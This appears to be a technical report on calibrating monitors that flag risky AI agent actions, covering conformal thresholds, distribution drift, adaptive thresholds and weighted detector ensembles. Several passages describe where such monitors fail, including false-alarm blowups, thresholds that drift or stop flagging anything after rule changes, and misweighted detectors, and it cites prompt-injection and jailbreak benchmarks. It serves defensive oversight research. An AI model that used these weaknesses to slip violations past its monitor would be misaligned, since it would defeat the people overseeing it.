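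Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations on four benchmarks. The monitors predict whether an input is high-stakes (Models Under Pressure), whether a model will refuse a request (LASR), whether an agent will carry out a hidden instruction (AgentDojo), and whether an agent will fail a task in a customer-management website (ST-WebAgentBench). Gao set every threshold for 95% confidence, then ran each monitor once on separate test data.

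| Benchmark | Alarm unit | Harmless units for calibration | False alarms, 5% target | Detected, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Detected, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | One input | 69 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| LASR | One request | 372 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Ten attempts at one case | 100 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | All runs of one task template | 23 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

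On AgentDojo, all three monitors had false alarm rates well above the 10% target. An AgentDojo case can contain both safe and unsafe attempts, and Gao counted a case as a false alarm if any safe attempt in it scored above the threshold. Of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, the activation monitor had false alarms on 14 (18.7%), while the text-only monitor and the combined text-and-activation monitor each had false alarms on 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had been independent draws from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%.

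The agent, monitor and threshold stayed the same, but the test cases used different user tasks from the calibration cases. That difference was apparently enough to nearly double the false-alarm rate. Gao had calibrated on the correct unit and had enough units for a finite threshold.

ST-WebAgentBench had too few independent units. Its test portion contained 2,237 recorded actions from 173 runs, but only 28 harmless task templates. Treating the actions as independent would have produced a threshold with a meaningless confidence level.

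Ranking single attempts well didn't help either. On AgentDojo, a second activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. At the 5% target, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

Duplicate requests also create dependence. Of LASR's 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in its official training data, including 52 that Gao had used for calibration. Gao repeated the test on the other 762. The activation monitor's false-alarm rates on those were 1.8% and 6.4%, so the overlap doesn't explain why it met its targets. A company whose agents receive the same ticket every week should also test its monitor without the duplicates.

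An overall rate also doesn't show where the alarms fall. AgentDojo divides its cases into suites, each built around a different set of workplace tools. At the 5% target, the text-only monitor's two false alarms and all its correct detections were in the Slack suite. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3% in that suite and 2.7% overall. Two false alarms are too few to say much about Slack, but a guarantee on the average rate doesn't prevent one team's agents from getting nearly all the false alarms. The company could set a separate threshold for each kind of work, but each threshold would need its own calibration set, and several of the AgentDojo suites were too small for that.

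### Whole runs under a changing workload

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) calibrates on complete runs, from the user's request through every retrieval and tool call to the final answer. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and the run's score is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − Sₜ)

Ten steps that each score 0.05 give a run score of 0.40, compared with 0.05 under the company's rule, so this formula is better at catching runs with many mildly suspicious steps. Calibration uses only the finished score, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the steps being independent, even though the formula looks like a calculation for independent steps.

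The method then limits the share of all runs that fail and still get accepted. This differs from a miss rate, which is the share of failures that get accepted.

Opoku and Banahene argue that a monitor has to score an agent's earlier steps because the final answer can look fine even when the agent retrieved the wrong document. Their most realistic test used scripted agents that answered questions by retrieving passages and sometimes using a counting tool. In the second half, retrieval got worse and more tasks needed the tool. The target was 8%.

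| Method | Runs that failed and were accepted, after the change |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% |
| Retrieval only | 14.5% |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | 22.9% |
| Whole run, adjusted for drift | 5.5% |

Calibrating on whole runs wasn't enough once the workload had changed. A fixed threshold let through nearly three times as many failures as the target allowed, and did worse than a threshold based on retrieval alone. The adjusted version gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones, and is more cautious when few of them do. It met the target, but mostly by accepting very few runs, since it intervened on 86.4% of tasks. By the paper's definition of the loss, accepted runs that had failed made up 5.5% of all tasks. Only 13.6% of tasks were accepted, so about 40% of the accepted runs were failures.

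The formal limit for the adjusted version depends on an estimate of how fast the risk changes as runs become less similar. In another test, the estimated allowance for drift and sampling was 67.5 percentage points. Adding that to the 8% target gives a limit of 75.5%, which is too high to be useful.

### Giving old tasks less weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit that holds without assuming the tasks are similar. Before looking at the scores, the company gives each stored task a weight between 0 and 1. The new task gets a weight of 1 and counts as if its score were infinitely high. The threshold is the lowest stored score such that tasks scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

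For a monitor, the result is

false-alarm rate ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of stored task *i*, and *dᵢ* is its *swap distance*. The swap distance is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole score sequence, which ends with the new task, and its distribution after task *i* and the new task trade places. This distance is zero for exchangeable data, so weighting does not reduce validity in that case.

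Suppose the company has 100 old tasks with a swap distance of 0.2 and 100 recent ones with a distance of zero. With equal weights, the loss is at most 100 × 0.2 / 201, or about 10 percentage points, so a 5% target could become 15%. If each old task gets a weight of 0.25, the maximum loss falls to 25 × 0.2 / 126, or about 4 points.

Lower weights mean that the threshold depends on fewer tasks. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

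(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which falls from 200 to 125² / 106.25, or about 147.

| Weight of each old task | Possible loss, swap distance 0.2 | Possible loss, independent tasks that differ by 0.2 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 17.9 points | 200 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 points | 11.9 points | 180 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 points | 7.1 points | 147 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The third column is included because it is easy to confuse the swap distance with the distance between an old task and a new one when reading the 0.2. A swap moves two tasks, so if the tasks are independent and an old one differs from a new one by a total variation distance of 0.2, the swap distance can be as large as 2 × 0.2 − 0.2², or 0.36.

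In this example the company should drop the old tasks. The 100 recent ones are enough for a 5% target, and using them alone involves no loss. If they are independent, they are enough even with 95% confidence. Keeping the old tasks at a quarter of their weight makes the threshold less variable, but that hardly justifies a possible four extra percentage points of false alarms.

Weights make more sense when the workload drifts gradually, because there is no obvious place to cut the log. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink with age, for example by 1% per task. The effective sample size then levels off at 199, however long the log is. If tasks are independent and their distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation with each task, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. If it moves up to ten times as fast, the loss is at most 20 points. After a sudden change, the limit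 on the loss shrinks by 1% with each later task, to 37 points after 100 tasks and 5 points after 300.

They tested these weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, aiming for 90% of prediction intervals to contain the true value. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 85.2%, and the weighted version achieved 89.0%. When they shuffled the data to make it exchangeable, both came close to 90%.

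### Why the bound holds

The proof adapts the argument that a new task is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The stored tasks form a line with the new task at the end, and each position has a weight. A position is "high" if its score is above the weighted 95th percentile of all the scores in the line. Whatever the scores are, the high positions together hold at most 5% of the weight.

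Suppose we draw a position at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The chance that it is high is at most 5%. We then swap the new task with the task at that position. If the data are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution of the line, so the new task ends up in a high position at most 5% of the time.

If the data aren't exchangeable, a trade with task *i* can change the probability of any event by at most *dᵢ*, by the definition of total variation distance. Averaging *dᵢ* over the random draw gives the extra term in the bound. The trade is used only in the proof, and the monitor never has to make one. The real threshold is at least as high as the percentile in this argument, because the threshold is computed with the new score set to infinity and no stored task weighs more than the new one.

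*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from false alarms to the monotone losses of conformal risk control, such as missed violations. The proof is much the same, except that the extra term is multiplied by the range of the loss. The company's limit is half a minute of wasted review time per harmless task, with a maximum loss of 30 minutes. Four percentage points of 30 minutes is 1.2 minutes, so the possible excess is more than twice the limit.

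All these calculations assume the distance is known, but Farinhas and colleagues point out that it typically isn't. A company that knows roughly which tasks are outdated can choose sensible weights, but that knowledge isn't enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate. If the company has labels for recent harmless tasks, it can estimate the rate without the distance by counting how many of those tasks score above the threshold.

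### Correcting for a known change in the mix

Sometimes the company knows exactly how its workload has changed. Suppose database migrations made up 10% of harmless tasks when it built its calibration set and now make up 20%, but the migrations themselves haven't changed. Reweighting the calibration set works here, though it can't help when a definition changes. Each stored migration gets a weight of 2, and every other task gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. Statisticians call these weights *likelihood ratios*.

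Suppose 20 of the 199 stored tasks are migrations, and six of the nine scores above the old threshold belong to them. The old threshold flags 30% of migrations and 1.7% of other tasks. Overall, it flagged 5% of the old traffic but flags about 7% of the new. To correct for this, the company raises the threshold until the total weight of the stored tasks above it is within a limit. That limit is about 8 if the incoming task is a migration and about 9 if it isn't. The nine tasks above the old threshold have a total weight of 14.7.

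The limit differs because the incoming task's own weight counts toward the total. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) describes this construction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. If the ratios are exactly right, the original guarantee holds in full on the new traffic, however large the shift, without the extra term in the bound from Barber and colleagues. However, it offers no protection if the ratios are wrong. The guarantee also requires that inputs keep their labels and that every kind of task in the new traffic appeared in the old.

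The company can easily count migrations, but for a change in wording, tools or coding style, it would have to estimate the ratio from text. A common method is to train a small classifier to tell old tasks from new ones and use its odds as the weight. Leong (2026) tried this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* with four models that label prompts safe or unsafe, and it failed for three of them.

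The small classifier used each safety model's internal representation of a prompt, which has between 768 and 4,096 numbers. With 300 calibration prompts and a few hundred new ones, it could separate old from new perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new, which made all their ratios close to zero. Leong had set a minimum weight of 0.1 to keep the calculation stable, so all 300 prompts got the same weight and the calibration was not corrected.

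The usual warning sign, a low effective sample size, didn't appear. The effective sample size was about 300, the maximum, which would normally mean that the threshold had plenty of support. To see how much of the separation was real, Leong randomly split old prompts for one of the failing models into two groups and trained the small classifier to tell them apart. It got 94% of its training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, because it had memorized the prompts. A company can run the same test on a single month of its own traffic, and should also count how many weights are at the minimum.

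Leong partly repaired the method by compressing the representations to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The table shows how often the resulting set of labels contained the correct one. The target was 90%.

| Safety model | Correct label included, full representation | Correct label included, 32 numbers | Effective sample size, 32 numbers |
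|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.5% | 88.5% | 20 |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 89.5% | 85 |

These gains of 33 and 20.5 points are for one kind of shift, the arrival of publicly known jailbreak prompts. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 numbers, and both models' weights collapsed at 128. For Llama Guard 3, the repaired threshold depends on the equivalent of 20 prompts, so it would vary a lot between calibration sets.

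The test also changed both the inputs and the labels, because every calibration prompt was harmless and every new one was harmful. The experiment is good evidence that the weights can fail without anyone noticing, but much weaker evidence that compression would restore a coding monitor's false-alarm rate.

### Mistaking variety for drift

The company has to detect drift before it can correct for it. Leong used a detector that compares recent scores with a frozen reference sample. It measures the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. An alarm means that the traffic seems to have changed, but it doesn't mean that any particular prompt is harmful.

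Leong calibrated the detector on harmless prompts from a single dataset, then ran it on a mix of harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing, code and long conversations. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The result covers only one safety model, but a company could easily make the same mistake by calibrating a drift detector on bug fixes and then running it on every team's agents. It might then throw away a good calibration set because of the false alarms.

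A mixed workload can be exchangeable if the proportions stay the same and the tasks arrive in random order. The reference sample needs the same mix as the live traffic. This also applies to martingale monitors, which accumulate evidence of change over time. If one team runs all its builds overnight, the scores will shift every evening even though the daily mix is constant. The company could compare each night with earlier nights, or compare whole days.

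### When agents' choices shape later data

An agent that succeeds with one approach may use it again on the next ticket, and a scheduler may send more work to whichever agent did well last week. Later tasks then depend on earlier ones, and reordering the log would change its probability.

Stanton, Liu and colleagues, in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that a valid conformal threshold exists even then. Suppose the company knows the full collection of scores, including the new one, but has lost track of their order. For each score, it asks how likely it is that this was the last to arrive:

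weight of task i = (probability of all orderings that end with i) / (probability of all orderings)

Suppose a log contains two scores, 0.3 and 0.7, one from an old task and one from a new task. If the data are exchangeable, each score is equally likely to be the new one, so each gets a weight of 0.5. But if agents take more risks after an easy success, 0.3 followed by 0.7 might be three times as likely as the reverse. The 0.7 would then have a 75% chance of being the new score and get a weight of 0.75. Exchangeability is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

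These weights are generally impossible to calculate directly. For 200 tasks, the number of orderings has 375 digits, and the company would need the probability of every one. Stanton and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that past data affect which inputs come next but never change the chance of each label for a given input. The label probabilities then cancel out, leaving only the probabilities of choosing the inputs. They also developed practical versions that account for up to four steps of feedback.

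They tested these on protein design, where a machine-learning system repeatedly chose which protein to try next, and on active learning, where it chose which example to label. In the protein tests, the prediction sets kept their intended coverage even in later rounds. When the researchers also limited how strongly the system could favor particular examples, it explored slowly until it had seen enough data, and its prediction intervals stayed narrow.

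In those experiments, the researchers wrote the selection rule themselves, so they could calculate the probability of each choice. A company can do the same for a scheduler that assigns tickets at random with logged probabilities. This is much harder for the agents themselves. A language model assigns a probability to each command it writes, but the next task also depends on tool output and what the user requests, and nobody has probabilities for those. Revising the definition of a violation would also break the fixed-label assumption. Where the probabilities aren't available, the company can instead adjust the threshold based on recent errors, which doesn't require a model of how the agents choose.

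## Running thresholds and expert weights

The rule for adjusting a threshold from recent errors fits on one line. After each task that turns out to be harmless, the company's monitor changes its threshold by

h × (flag − α)

Here *flag* is 1 if the monitor flagged the task and 0 otherwise, α is the target false-alarm rate, and *h* is the step size. With α and *h* both at 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0475, and a harmless task that passes lowers it by 0.0025.

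Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced this approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for data that change in unknown ways. They tested it on forecasts of the volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for 90% of the prediction intervals to contain the true value. Averaged over two years at a time, the rate stayed near 90% for all 12. A version that never adjusted was far from 90% for some of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

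### Why the false-alarm rate stays near its target

Add up the changes over *N* harmless tasks, and everything between the first threshold and the last cancels:

last threshold − first threshold = h × (false alarms − αN)

The left side can't be large. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 1 or more flags nothing and can only come down. A threshold below 0 flags everything and can only go up. The threshold therefore stays inside a band of width 1 + h, and dividing by *hN* gives

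|false-alarm rate − α| ≤ (1 + h) / (hN)

With h = 0.05, the number of false alarms in any stretch of harmless tasks differs by at most 21 from the number the target allows. That is 10.5 percentage points over 200 tasks and 2.1 over 1,000. The bound is tighter when the starting point is known. If it is 0.62, false alarms can exceed the target number by at most about 8.6, or 4.3 percentage points over 200 tasks.

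Unlike the guarantee for a calibration set, this one doesn't require exchangeable tasks, but it covers only the average over a stretch of tasks and gives no probability for the next one. Neither guarantee limits missed violations. This one also requires a label for every harmless task, or larger steps for the reviewed tasks to make up for the unreviewed ones.

### The day the rules change

The argument above holds however the monitor computes its scores, as long as they lie between 0 and 1, the monitor flags every score above the threshold, and the labels are correct. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the bound for scoring functions that change arbitrarily at every step. If the company switches from the average to the maximum, the limit of 21 still holds for any stretch, including one that starts at the switch.

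It also stays valid under a new definition of a violation if reviewers apply that definition from the day it takes effect. If the rules are loosened and reviewers keep using the old definition, newly permitted tasks still count as violations and never enter the update. The monitor could then flag every one of those tasks without its threshold moving.

But the bound allows the extra false alarms to arrive all at once. Suppose the switch to the maximum raises the scores of harmless tasks by 0.28, so that the right threshold goes from 0.62 to 0.90. With a step size of 0.05, the threshold needs 0.28 / 0.05 = 5.6 more false alarms than usual to climb that far. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) proves that if independent scores all rise by a fixed amount *d*, the number of extra false alarms is within one of *d*/*h*, where *h* is the step size, however noisy the scores are. In the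 worst case, the company's monitor would flag eight harmless tasks in a row, which would raise the threshold from 0.62 to 1.

The monitor adjusts more slowly to the opposite change, which is probably more dangerous because people complain about false alarms but may not notice missing alarms. If the company goes back to the average, the monitor's threshold is 0.28 too high and falls by only 0.0025 per quiet task. The correction takes at least 112 harmless tasks, during which the monitor misses violations it should catch.

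A smaller step makes the threshold steadier but slows both recoveries. The last column below is based on Atarmla's approximation for a stable workload and the assumption that 0.5% of harmless tasks fall in each 0.01-wide score interval near the threshold.

| Step size | Most extra false alarms in any stretch | Extra false alarms after scores rise by 0.28 | Harmless tasks needed after scores fall by 0.28 | Standard deviation of the threshold |
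|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 | 5.6 | at least 112 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 28 | at least 560 | 0.022 |
| 0.005 | 201 | 56 | at least 1,120 | 0.015 |

With a constant step, the threshold never settles. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that even when the data and the scoring stay the same, the threshold will sooner or later flag everything, later flag nothing, and keep returning to both extremes. If the step shrinks at a suitable rate, the threshold converges to the right value. But if the monitor had run for a year before the rules were revised, its step would be tiny by then, and the threshold would adjust slowly to the new rules.

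They therefore extend the bound to steps that can grow again. Suppose the step shrinks from 0.05 to 0.005, returns to 0.05 on the day of the revision, and shrinks again. The allowance over the whole history then rises from 210 false alarms to 588. Both figures are worst cases, and in the example restoring the step cuts the extra false alarms from about 56 to about 6. A company that revises its own rules knows the date, so it can restore the step on exactly that day.

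### An alarm rate that is always on target

The number of extra false alarms equals the threshold's movement divided by *h*, so the false-alarm rate over a long stretch is a poor sign of whether anything has changed. Over 1,000 independent harmless tasks, the rate has a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points for a fixed threshold, but only about 0.14 for the running threshold under the table's assumptions and with a step of 0.05. In Atarmla's simulations, the usual formula overstated the variation by a factor of 5.2 over 3,200 scores. A rate of 5.5% over the 1,000 tasks would look normal by the usual test, even though it means that the threshold has risen by 0.25. Plotting the threshold is an easier way to see such changes.

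Atarmla mainly addresses monitors that adjust their thresholds without labels to keep the share of *all* tasks they flag near the target. Suppose one agent's scores rise by 0.0001 per task. With a step of 0.05, the threshold rises with them, and the monitor flags 5.2% of tasks instead of 5%. After 2,000 tasks, the scores have risen by 0.2, but the monitor has raised only four extra alarms. Updating only on harmless tasks prevents violations from pulling the threshold up, provided that reviewers recognize the violations.

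### Score units and target levels

Gibbs and Candès store an adjusted target level instead of the threshold, and read the threshold from the calibration scores at that level. The level falls after a false alarm and rises after a harmless task that triggers no alarm. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) shows that this is the same update as the one it calls quantile tracking, but applied to ranks instead of scores.

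The difference hardly matters until the score changes. Suppose live tasks score a little higher than the calibration set, and the company's threshold has risen with experience from the 190th smallest score to the 194th. The threshold has then gone from 0.62 to 0.68 in score units, or from 5% to 3% as a level.

Now the company replaces the average with the maximum and recomputes all 199 calibration scores. The stored threshold of 0.68 was set on the old scale. If it falls at the 120th smallest of the new scores, the monitor will flag about 40% of harmless tasks like those in the set. If the company stored the target rate of 3% instead, it can still use the 194th smallest score as the threshold, which might now be 0.93.

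So the level keeps its meaning, but it may no longer be the right level. The company moved to 3% because live tasks scored higher than the calibration set on the average, and they may not on the maximum. The level also helps only if someone recomputes the calibration scores. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, criticize earlier adaptive methods for not updating old calibration errors when the prediction model changed. Their method recomputes all the errors in its window after every new observation, and its intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of other online methods. They had to restrict it to models with a shortcut formula for recomputing the errors. The company doesn't need a shortcut because it has only 199 tasks to rescore and has stored their detector outputs.

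Levels also have a drawback, because with 199 scores, a level below 0.5% has no finite threshold. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, six false alarms in a row would take the company's level from 3% to 0.15%. The monitor would then flag nothing, not even violations, until 14 harmless tasks had passed. A threshold in score units never becomes infinite, but one above 1 also flags nothing.

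The PID paper (the name comes from a standard type of controller in engineering) also has a design that suits revisions. It splits the threshold into a forecast and a correction:

threshold = forecast + h × (false alarms so far − αN)

The forecast can be any function of past data, so the company can use the ordinary conformal threshold from its calibration set as the forecast. Before the revision, the forecast is 0.62 and the correction is 0.06, so the running threshold is 0.68. After the revision, the company replaces 0.62 with the recomputed 0.90 and keeps the correction, which gives 0.96. If both scores and forecasts stay between 0 and 1, the number of false alarms since the start stays within 21 of its target, however the forecast changes. The correction is still in the old score units and may be too large or too small on the new scale, but that error is much smaller than the error from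 leaving the whole threshold at 0.68.

### AdaptNC and coverage shock

No single step size suits both a quiet month and a revision. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), therefore proposes DtACI, which runs several copies of the level at once, each with its own step size, and uses their weighted average. Copies whose levels have recently been close to the level that was needed get more weight. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines whole PID controllers in a similar way, and *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) proves long-run coverage for a smoothed, randomized version of the combination.

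*AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) changes the score as well as the threshold. It predicts regions that should contain a robot's next positions 90% of the time. It uses DtACI to update the threshold, which determines the region's size, at every step. It refits the score, which determines the region's shape, every 20 or 100 steps because wind, worn motors or changed behavior can push errors in a new direction.

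After each refit, the stored levels still match the old score. Tumu and colleagues call the resulting errors *coverage shock* and measure it by how far the best level jumps from one step to the next. Their method, AdaptNC, corrects for this by replaying recent data. It resets the levels and their weights to their starting values, rescores the most recent observations with the new shape, and reruns the updates on them as if the new score had been in use all along.

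They tested this in three settings, with 50 runs of 6,000 steps in each. The table shows how often the region contained the true outcome, with the region's average size in brackets.

| Setting | Fixed score, adaptive threshold | New scores, no replay | New scores with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor localization | 92.2% (43.1) | 94.8% (38.6) | 90.6% (27.8) |
| Robots moving among each other | 80.0% (52.7) | 87.9% (73.5) | 91.6% (43.6) |
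| Drone with failing motors | 87.4% (0.44) | 80.1% (0.07) | 92.5% (0.04) |

In two of the three settings, changing the score without replay left the result further from 90% than never changing it. Some results were above 90% and others below, so a company can't assume that a stale threshold will err on the side of caution.

AdaptNC's region was so large that it excluded nothing in about a quarter of its steps, compared with about a fifth for DtACI. Those steps count as successes, which raises the reported coverage. For indoor localization, coverage in the remaining steps must have been roughly 87%. In a monitor, such a region would correspond to a threshold that flags nothing. Tumu and colleagues suggest switching to a safe fallback controller at those times, which for the company could mean sending everything to review.

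AdaptNC refits its score many times, and its long-run guarantee requires the disturbance from replay to fade on average. A rule revision happens once, so it is simpler to analyze. The company starts from the recomputed threshold of 0.90 and applies the update to the new scores of its recent harmless tasks, in their original order. Under the earlier assumptions, with a step of 0.05, the starting value loses about 2.5% of its influence with each task and has less than 1% left after 200 tasks. With a step of 0.005, falling below 1% takes about 2,000 tasks.

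Setting the threshold by replay changes it outside the update rule, which raises the allowance of 21 by at most 0.28 / 0.05 = 5.6 for any stretch that spans the revision. Stretches that begin after the revision keep the allowance of 21. The looser bound is a minor drawback, because without replay the monitor would need about six real false alarms to reach the same threshold.

### How Hedge weights the detectors

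The company's weights on detectors A, B and C come from a method called Hedge, which Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, developed for dividing resources among several options. After each labeled task, every detector gets a *loss*. Here it is the squared difference between the detector's score and the label, with 0 for harmless and 1 for a violation. If *Lᵢ* is the total loss of detector *i* so far, its weight is proportional to

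exp(−η Lᵢ)

where η is the learning rate. On the harmless build task, the scores of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.85 give losses of 0.04, 0.81 and 0.72. With η = 0.5, weights that started at a third each become 42% for A, 28% for B and 30% for C.

The usual measure of such a method is *regret*, the monitor's total loss minus the total loss of the best single detector. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, give a bound for squared error, and the proof is short. Let *W* be the sum of exp(−ηLᵢ) over all *K* detectors. It starts at *K*, and each task multiplies it by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). For squared error between 0 and 1 and η = 0.5, that average is at most exp(−η × the combined score's loss). If the monitor's own total loss is *L*, then *W* ends at no more than K × exp(−ηL). But *W* is a sum, so it is also at least exp(−ηLᵢ) for every detector.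 Putting the two together gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + (ln K) / η

For three detectors, this is 2.2 units of loss regardless of the number of tasks. For other losses between 0 and 1, which may not have this property, the lecture text *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a best learning rate that corresponds to a regret of √(2N ln K), or about 47 over 1,000 tasks.

A monitor can have low regret and still detect violations poorly. If 1% of tasks are violations, a useless detector that always outputs 0 has an average loss of 0.01 per task. A better detector that outputs 0.2 for harmless tasks and 0.9 for violations has an average loss of about 0.04, so Hedge would shift weight to the useless detector. The company can fix this by multiplying each harmless task's loss by 1/99. The useless detector's average loss stays at 0.01, but the better detector's falls to about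 0.0005, and the regret bound still holds.

### Old weights under new rules

Squared error doesn't involve the threshold, so the weights stay correct when the target changes, but not when the definition of a violation changes. If the company bans every upload outside the repository, the build task becomes a violation. B's loss on that task then falls from 0.81 to 0.01, and A's rises from 0.04 to 0.64. The difference between their losses shifts by 1.4 on this one task, and would shift by 28 over 20 tasks like it, but the stored weights still reflect the old losses.

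The regret bound remains true as a statement about losses under the old definition. For losses under the new one, the old weights act as starting weights, and a more general form of Mourtada and Maillard's bound applies. If a detector has weight *w* on the day of the revision, the monitor's loss from then on is at most

ln(1/w) / η

more than that detector's. That is small for a detector the monitor already favored and can be very large for one that it had nearly discarded.

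Suppose Hedge combines two detectors, A and B. A's total loss under the old rules was 20 lower than B's, but under the new rules B's loss is 0.1 lower on every task. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, B starts the new period with a weight of e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.0045%. Hedge gives the two equal weight only after 20 / 0.1 = 200 tasks, whatever the learning rate, and for most of that time the combined score comes almost entirely from A.

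The company could instead set a floor of 1% on each detector's weight. B then starts at odds of 1 to 99, and each task multiplies those odds by e^0.05. B reaches even odds after ln 99 / 0.05, or about 92 tasks.

| At the revision | B's starting weight | Tasks until B draws level | Most extra loss compared with B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights | 0.0045% | 200 | 20.0 |
| Keep them, with a 1% floor | 1% | 92 | 9.2 |
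| Reset to equal weights | 50% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Replay 100 tasks on which B is better by 0.1 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.01 |

A weight floor caps how far behind a detector can fall. At η = 0.5, the cap is ln 99 / 0.5, or 9.2 units. At η = 0.05, it would be 92 units, so the floor would not affect a lead of 20.

A reset and a replay both remove the old lead at once, but a replay also uses the old tasks as evidence of how the experts perform under the new rules. If A still does better once the labels are corrected, a replay will keep A's weight high.

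### When the best detector changes

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, designed the *Fixed Share* algorithm for cases where the best detector may change at unknown times. It makes the usual Hedge update, then takes a small share of every weight and spreads it over the detectors. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that a share of 0 gives the ordinary Hedge weights and a share of 1 gives a fixed mixture. DtACI uses the same sharing step to weight its copies of the level.

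Spreading 2% of the total weight evenly between two detectors after every task also guarantees each a weight of at least 1%. B's weight recovers faster than with a plain floor because B receives extra weight after every task, even while catching up. In the example, B reaches equal weight with A after about 38 tasks instead of 92. But A keeps receiving extra weight too, so B's weight levels off at about 83%, even though B is better on every task.

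Fixed Share is useful for changes that nobody announces. Mourtada and Maillard analyze a version in which the share at task *t* is 1/*t*. With three detectors, 2,000 tasks and one change halfway through, the monitor's loss is at most 33 units higher than the loss from using the best detector in each half. A company that knows when the change happened can reset Hedge at that point, which lowers this bound to 4.4 units.

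It can also share weight only once. A single share of 20% on the day of the revision would give B a weight of 10% and leave A with 90%. The monitor then loses at most 4.6 units more than B if B is now better, and at most 0.2 units more than A if A is still better. With a reset, both limits are 1.4 units. The single share makes sense if the company thinks the revision probably did not change the ranking of its detectors.

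### Detectors that don't always run

Suppose detector A runs on all 1,000 tasks, while detector B runs only on the 100 with network access. If A's average loss is 0.05, both overall and on those 100 tasks, and B's is 0.10, their total losses are 50 and 10. Weighting the detectors by total loss would give B nearly all the weight, even though it does worse on the tasks where both run.

Researchers call detectors like B *sleeping experts* or *specialists*. The standard solution is to treat an inactive detector as if it had made the monitor's prediction, which gives it the same loss as the monitor. If the monitor's loss is close to A's, B's total becomes about 55, and A correctly leads by 5. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) describes an equivalent update that leaves the weights of inactive detectors unchanged, raises those of active detectors that did better than the combined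 prediction, and lowers those of active detectors that did worse. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses sleeping experts in weather forecasting, where a forecaster may be good only in certain situations.

The regret bound is unchanged for the tasks on which a detector ran, but the detector's weight is no evidence of its quality on other tasks. If new rules make B run on every task, its old weight, which comes from the 100 tasks with network access, may be wrong for the rest. A detector that was switched off during a revision has a similar problem, because it comes back with a weight based on the old definition.

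### Adding a detector

When the company adds detector D for leftover background processes, it has to assign D a past loss. Suppose the total losses after 1,000 tasks are 50 for A, 70 for B, 60 for C and 51 for the monitor. If D starts at zero, it gets nearly all the weight before it has scored any tasks.

Mourtada and Maillard's GrowingHedge instead treats a new detector as if it had done as well as the monitor so far, so D starts with 51 units of loss, which gives it a weight of 38%. That is still a lot for an untested detector, but the company can scale the starting weight. At a tenth of the usual size, D would begin at 6%, but the monitor's future loss could then exceed D's by up to 5.7 units, compared with 2.0 at the larger weight.

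If the log contains the inputs D needs, the company can run D on the old tasks and use D's actual losses. Removing a detector is simpler because the company only has to scale up the remaining weights to total 100%, which keeps their ratios the same.

### What replay needs from the log

A company that logs only decisions and labels can reconstruct its old running threshold exactly if it knows the step size and target, because the threshold then depends only on its starting value, the number of false alarms and the number of harmless tasks. The company can't work out where the threshold would be under any other rule. A combined score of 0.65 doesn't show whether A, B or C was responsible, so the company can't use it to recompute the weights or a different combination.

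| What the log holds | What the company can rebuild |
|---|---|
| Decisions and labels | The old threshold |
| Combined scores and labels | The running threshold for a new target |
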